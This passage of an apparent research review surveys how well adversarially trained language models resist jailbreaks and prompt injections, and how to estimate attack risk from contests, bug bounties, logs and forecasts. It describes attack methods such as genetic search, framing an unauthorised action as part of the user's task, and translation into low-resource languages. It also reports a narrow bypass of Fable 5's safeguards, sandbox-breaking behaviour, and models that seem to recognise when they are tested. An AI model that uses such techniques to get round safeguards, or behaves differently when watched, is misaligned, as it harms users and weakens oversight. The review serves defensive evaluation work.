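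The test requests were at least different from the training requests, so the model had not simply memorised its prompts. The weakness also existed before anyone trained on it. In the original tests by Lüdke and colleagues, diffusion-generated prompts that had not been optimised against the target models succeeded on 88% to 100% of requests against three defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The same prompts often worked on several models, which suggests that they exploit weaknesses the models share.

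The diffusion-only model offers a better test of the objection, because its training included none of the other four attacks and no embedding search. Compared with the undefended model, attack success fell from 0.39 to 0.20 for optimised strings, from 0.30 to 0.13 for prompts revised by another model, and from 0.33 to 0.04 for repeated plain requests, but only from 0.99 to 0.88 for random alterations. Training on one generator's prompts gave uneven protection against other attacks, and a defender who saw only the result on the generator's own prompts could not have predicted where it would fail.

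Hu and colleagues motivate their method with two simple failures, on requests in the past tense and on requests in other languages, but they don't test it on either kind of request.

### Holding out whole kinds of attack

A stricter test keeps entire kinds of attack out of training. Chen and colleagues did this for prompt injection. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on injections that another model proposed and refined, and tested it on two other search methods and on an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. The test tasks also came from different data. These were the shares of tasks on which an injection succeeded, in per cent:

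| Training | Fixed templates (6 tries) | Genetic search (800) | Tree search (800) | Trained attacker (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| On fixed templates | 1.8 | 89.1 | 84.6 | 95.1 |
| On generated attacks | – | 29.2 | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| On generated attacks, new loss | 1.4 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 7.0 |

The model trained on fixed templates fails on 1.8% of tasks under fixed templates and on 85% to 95% under the other attacks. The number of tries does not explain this difference, since the trained attacker had only ten. An evaluation with fixed templates would barely have distinguished this model from the best one, which fails on 1.4% of tasks under them.

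The last row uses the same kind of generated attacks as the row above it, but a different training objective. The standard objective keeps the model close to the undefended model's behaviour on the injected input, where the undefended model often obeys the injection. The new objective compares the model with the undefended model's behaviour on the same input without the injection. This change alone cut attack success rates on Llama by a factor of 2.4 to 3.4, so the risk can be lowered without training on broader attacks.

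Two of the three test attacks are still search methods, like the training attack. The third, which is not a search method, was no harder to resist. Chen and colleagues also found that training on text protected a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, against instructions written into images. An adaptive attack with up to 1,600 tries never succeeded against this model, but had a success rate of 77% to 100% against the version trained on fixed templates.

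This larger model trained on a saved set of injections that had worked against Llama, so its training attacks were not adapted to its own weights. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, a standard fixed attack never succeeded against it, but genetic search with 800 tries succeeded on 8.8% of the tasks. Many of the attacks that still succeeded presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. Chen and colleagues expect future attacks to rely more on this kind of deception.

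In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to write jailbreaks, without showing it any known ones. They used the attacker's successful prompts to train Llama-3.1-8B, then tested the trained model on five kinds of attack not used in training. The average harm score, which ranges from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a convincing, specific harmful answer, fell by 43%, from 0.479 to 0.272.

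They then repeated the training with prompts from one of the five test attacks, in which another model revises the prompt after each refusal. The average reduction was only 29%, even though this model was trained on one of the test attacks and the first model was trained on none. This is good evidence that the variety of training attacks matters, although the experiments used a single base model and relied on language models as judges.

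The gains were again uneven. On one benchmark, training reduced the harm score by 75% for attacks built by a genetic algorithm but by only 20% for prompts revised after each refusal. For requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Guarani, the harm score rose from 0.040 to 0.115, and the refusal rate fell from 92% to 77%. Markasserithodi and colleagues consider the absolute harm small. Still, the training lowered the average risk while raising the risk from translation, so an attacker who prefers translation would do better against the trained model.

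The model also learned to refuse safe prompts that resembled the style of its training attacks, many of which used fictional scenes. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but complied with only 44% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 8% of those set in games or stories.

### Fixed prompts and persistent attackers

Some recent defences have much better reported results on unseen attacks, but their tests measure something easier. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken the output of some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words. No attack runs against the model as it learns, so this is not adversarial training in the usual sense. With only 30 training prompts, half of them harmless, the method raised the share of attack prompts that Llama-3.1 rejected from 87.5% to 99.6%, and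 the share that OpenChat-3.5, an open model with weaker safeguards, rejected from 43.2% to 91.6%. Six of the nine kinds of attack in the test were absent from training.

These rates are per prompt. If every attempt had an independent 0.43% chance of getting past the defended Llama model, an attacker with 800 attempts would succeed 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but a persistent attacker could still succeed often against a model that rejects nearly 100% of attack prompts.

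A model can also reach a high rejection rate by refusing nearly everything. When Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama-3.1's weights on the same 30 prompts, the model rejected 98.7% of the attacks but answered only 4.4% of harmless requests.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for prompts that try to extract a model's hidden instructions. The researchers trained the detector on three of four kinds of attack and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each kind. It caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. But all four kinds have the same narrow goal, so the detector has an easier task than a model that must resist any harmful request in any wording.

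### Choosing the attacks to train on

Reweighting the training attacks takes less computation than generating new ones. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) apply distributionally robust optimisation to training on perturbed embeddings. They give more weight to examples with a high loss, but keep the weights within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of equal weighting. On Mistral-7B, reweighting cut the average success rate over four kinds of attack from 44% to 21% for one training method. They tested each attack on only 40 requests.

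Because the weights apply only to prompts already in the training set, this method can't make up for attacks missing from that set. It can also make a model refuse more often. With one version, attacks on Llama-3-8B had an average success rate of zero, but the model scored only 65% on a set of simple harmless requests.

*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a defender choosing new training attacks should start with the ones that succeed most often. For ten kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3-8B, it compared how often each kind broke the undefended model with how much examples of that kind improved safety when used as a defence. The rank correlation was 0.215, which is indistinguishable from zero for ten items. Role-play prompts never broke the undefended model but were the second most useful for defence, while optimised strings broke it most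 often but ranked seventh in usefulness.

In this experiment, Zhou and colleagues put the examples in the model's prompt instead of training on them, so the ranking may differ for adversarial training. Hu and colleagues did find that the most effective prompts made the best training data, but they compared prompts from a single generator. Success rates may work well for choosing among similar prompts but poorly for choosing among different kinds of attack.

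## Attack data from people and deployed systems

A random sample of real attacks with known outcomes would give an unbiased estimate of the risk under attack, R_Q. In practice, that requires three conditions:

- Every attempt by the attackers of interest has the same chance of entering the sample.
- The attempts are on the model as its users meet it, with the same filters and monitoring.
- Someone correctly determines whether each sampled attempt succeeded.

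If some attempts are likelier than others to enter the sample, the error has a simple form. Let Y be 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, and let π be the chance that an attempt enters the sample. In a large sample, the measured rate approaches

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[\pi Y]}{\mathbb{E}_Q[\pi]}=R_Q+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_Q(\pi,Y)}{\mathbb{E}_Q[\pi]}$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and a monitoring system records 90% of the failed attacks but only 30% of the successful ones. The log then contains 855 failed attacks and 15 successful ones, so the success rate in the log is 1.7%, while the true rate is 5%.

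### Public competitions

The largest public data sets come from prize competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked AI agents with prompt injections in emails, code and web pages. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide it from the user.

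The participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded.

Rates for a single model also depend on what is counted. These are the figures for the most and least robust models in the contest:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
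|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Success of 2,679 attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 35% | 100% |

An attacker who improvises might succeed at roughly the rates in the top row, while one who starts from attacks that worked elsewhere would succeed about five times as often.

The contest does not meet the conditions for an unbiased estimate. Prize money and an interest in hacking attracted the participants, who may have little in common with criminals. They saw the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to cause, information that real attackers would have to find out or guess. They also had only one turn to attack.

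Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within one turn, not as real-world attack frequencies. But the rates are averages over participants of very different skill, and the best of them may succeed more often. The organisers also removed exact duplicates, so an attack that someone sent repeatedly to the same model in the same scenario counts once. A real attacker will probably repeat an attack that works.

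Skill was very unequal. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and a single participant had contributed all of them. The attempts are therefore far from independent, and the data contain less information than their number suggests. If each participant makes m attempts and the outcomes of one person's attempts have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the success rate grows by a factor of

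$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here m averages 585. Even a correlation of 0.02 would multiply the variance by almost 13 and make a confidence interval 3.6 times as wide. Dziemian and colleagues give an interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that use software tools. This is probably much too narrow for a new group of attackers.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, larger contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Every model failed at least once on every harmful behaviour the organisers had set as a target. When the organisers ran a selected subset of the attacks, most models failed on close to 100% of the behaviours within ten queries.

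### People and search algorithms on the same tasks

Generated attacks cost much less than human ones, so it matters how closely they match them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with automated methods and a contest of over 500 people. Earlier evaluations of most of the defences had found attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. For one defence, which trains a model against prompt injections, the reported rate was 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but an automated search that adapted to the model succeeded on 96% of the tasks.

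People and the search algorithm attacked the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the people, because up to about 500 of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time.

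Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues add that people put more effort into some scenarios than others. The results are good evidence that a search can miss attacks that people find, but they only weakly suggest that a typical skilled person does better than the search.

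The contest also shows how much a success rate depends on who is attacking and what they have learned. For five of the defences, the organisers ran the same task with and without the defence, on six models each. In 17 of these 30 comparisons, participants succeeded more often with the defence in place. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, the success rate was 9.3% without a detector called PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A detector that only blocks suspicious text can hardly make the same attacks more successful, so the attacks were probably different. Perhaps participants had practised on the undefended version, or weaker participants had given up.

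Researchers can also pool human attacks with automated ones. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. Seven experts spent 144 hours on attacks, at a cost of about $20,000, and 386 of their 2,894 strategies worked on at least one model, in text or image form. The main measure counts a task as broken if any known attack, human or automated, succeeds on it. This gives a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate for those tasks, which is useful to a defender but doesn't estimate how often real attacks succeed.

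### Repeated attempts

Developers now publish some attack success rates by number of attempts in system cards, which report a model's test results. According to VentureBeat, when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after the same number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

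Rates for one attempt can't simply be extrapolated to many. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would reach 78.6% after only eight attempts and near certainty long before the 200th. The real curve is flatter because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attempts within a scenario are independent, with a chance of success p that varies between scenarios. Then after k attempts the average success rate is

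$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big]\;\le\;1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^k$$

because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p. The simple calculation therefore gives an upper limit, unless attackers learn from their failures.

The newer Claude Opus 5 has much lower attack success rates. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a prompt-injection benchmark on which attackers succeeded against it in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, they succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. An operator would still need to know how many attempts real attackers make and how often they choose the kinds of task in the benchmark.

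### Bug bounties and the days after release

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one to test filters that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters had learned partly from automatically generated jailbreaks, so the bounty tested whether that training worked against attacks devised by people. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten target questions. The paper reports that the filters withstood these attempts over an estimated 4,720 hours of work, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

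The interval is wide because the researchers inferred the hours from a survey of active participants. Effort is hard to measure in a bounty, since some people use the free access for other purposes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tests a later version, counts queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. That rule removes idle users, but it could also exclude a skilled attacker whose prompts the filters rarely catch.

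Attackers also change once a defence is public. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), internal and external testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Within three days of the release, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and restricted access to the model.

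The bypass was narrow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker public models could find the same vulnerabilities and nobody had found a universal jailbreak by June 30. So the earlier tests were not wrong about universal jailbreaks, but they did not measure how soon someone would find a narrow bypass.

Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Since Anthropic built the filter to stop this technique, the 99% figure, like a training loss, is no basis for predicting how well the filter will block a new technique.

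### Logs from deployed systems

Logs provide the closest data on the attackers who matter because they record what people sent to the deployed model, but a successful attack may leave no sign that it succeeded. Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that after a researcher shared apparent jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous content. Such a review can miss successful attacks that its detection methods don't recognise.

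Detection is far from perfect even in controlled tests. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers labelled 600 jailbreak attempts by hand and compared their labels with those of three automated graders working together. The graders agreed with the people on 89.0% of the attempts but missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks, including 33% of those in biology. If graders miss a share a of successes and wrongly flag a share b of failures, a true success rate p appears as

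$$p(1-a)+(1-p)\,b$$

With a = 0.236 and no false alarms, a true success rate of 1% is recorded as 0.76%. If 1% of failed attacks are also flagged as successes, the recorded rate rises to 1.75%. When successes are rare, most recorded successes may therefore be false alarms unless someone checks the flagged cases.

Better detectors can correct this error if the old conversations still exist, but more data won't. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, according to IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). An attack that nobody recognises within that time may never be added to the attack data.

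Logs also go out of date when the developer updates the system. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that two families of attack succeeded in 2.72% of automated attempts on Fable 5 but 8.19% on its successor, Fable 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the filters of Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocked about 55% fewer requests than those of 5.1 in early testing, although Anthropic considers them just as robust. An operator who used logs from an earlier version would be estimating the risk of a different system, a problem that Perdomo and colleagues describe with their concept of decoupled risk.

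### When no attack succeeds

Tests of a strong defence often end without a single success, but the true rate may still be above zero. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 attempts and no success, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.1%, which would still mean 1,000 successes in a million attempts. A tester would need about three million attempts without a success to lower the limit to one in a million.

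The limit is valid only for independent attempts from the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose 30 people make 100 attempts each, and each person keeps using the same method, so their attempts either all fail or all succeed. The 3,000 attempts then provide only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the upper limit is 9.5%. If future attackers favour some kinds of attempt up to ten times as strongly as the testers did, the limit for 3,000 independent attempts also rises, from 0.1% to 1%.

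The same reasoning applies to hours of effort. If 4,720 hours produce no universal jailbreak and the chance of finding one is constant over time, the 95% upper limit on the rate is one per 1,575 hours. At that rate, a thousand people who each spend ten hours could find about six. One might be enough, because whoever finds it can publish it.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A test in which no prompt draws a harmful answer can still help estimate risk. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that is refused once may draw a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour. They then use the highest probabilities in a small sample of prompts to predict the highest probabilities in a much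 larger sample.

The method converts each probability p into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, suggests that in many cases the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line when ψ is high. Jones and colleagues fit that line, aψ + b, to the ten highest scores in the sample. The score that one prompt in n will exceed is then

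$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}$$

where a is negative. (The published formula has the sign of b reversed.)

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 divides −ln p by 1.5. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase does the same, so one prompt in 10,000 will exceed 4.6% and one in 100,000 will exceed 13%. A tester who tried only the 1,000 prompts might have seen no harmful response.

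Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used another model to generate 100,000 prompts for each substance. In most of the tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling many responses. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

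Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The largest misses must have involved very small probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

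In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the most dangerous prompt would work more than half the time.

Even when every single prompt is unlikely to work, the total risk can be high. For n prompts with one response each, the chance of at least one harmful response is

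$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance, the total is 63%.

The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues state both assumptions and suggest using past queries or a small trial release to get representative prompts. The forecasts also assume that the sample reaches far enough into the tail. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses a method that works 90% of the time, while all the others are nearly harmless. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including such a prompt, but a deployment with 90,000 prompts has an 83% chance. The ten highest scores in the sample would usually not reflect this risk, even though the distribution has not changed.

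### A safety case built on red-team effort

A developer may also need to know how much harm attackers would do, which depends on how many would give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could estimate that harm from red-team results. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold.

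The developer asks a red team, people hired to attack the system, to get answers to a set of harmful requests. For each red-team member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. The safeguards don't ban accounts during this test, so the developer adds the time that a real attacker would lose to each ban, which a separate team estimates.

An "uplift model" then converts time into risk using two other curves, based on expert surveys and capability tests. One gives a novice's chance of causing large-scale harm after a given amount of work, and the other gives how long novices are willing to keep trying. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Time spent evading safeguards leaves less time for the rest of the project.

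Here is how the calculation might go, with invented numbers and safeguards that take two months to evade:

| Time a novice will spend | Share of novices | Success without the assistant | Success with an unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 4% | 10% | 9% |
| All novices | 100% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.3% |

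The unprotected assistant adds 2.1 percentage points to the average novice's chance of success, and the protected one adds 0.7. Multiplying each figure by the number of novices who try and the harm from each success gives the added risk. If someone posts a working jailbreak online and the evasion time drops to zero, the protected assistant's added risk triples without any change to the model. The developer therefore keeps testing after release, watches black markets and social media for new jailbreaks, and has to respond before the estimate passes the threshold.

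The argument rests on these assumptions:

- The assistant can add to this class of harm only by helping novices along the one route studied.
- The test requests represent what such novices would ask.
- The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones.
- Red-team members are, on average, more competent than individual novices, with comparable resources and good incentives.
- The model behaves in the tests as it does in deployment.
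- The separate estimates for account bans and for fixing jailbreaks are cautious.
- The uplift model does not underestimate the current risk, or the risk over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly fail.
- The developer can correct the deployment within about a month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold.
- The safeguards stay in place and remain effective.

This approach avoids sampling from the attack distribution. The developer needs only a red team at least as capable as the attackers, which is easier to assemble when the attackers are novices than when they are professionals. But the approach compares the skill of individuals, and the competition data suggest that this is a weakness because attacks can be shared. One participant's attacks worked in 21 scenarios, and a novice could copy them without that participant's skill.

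There is also reason to doubt the assumption about the model's behaviour in tests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A separate filter's performance would not depend on the model's suspicions, so a developer could reduce this uncertainty by relying more on filters and less on the model's refusals.
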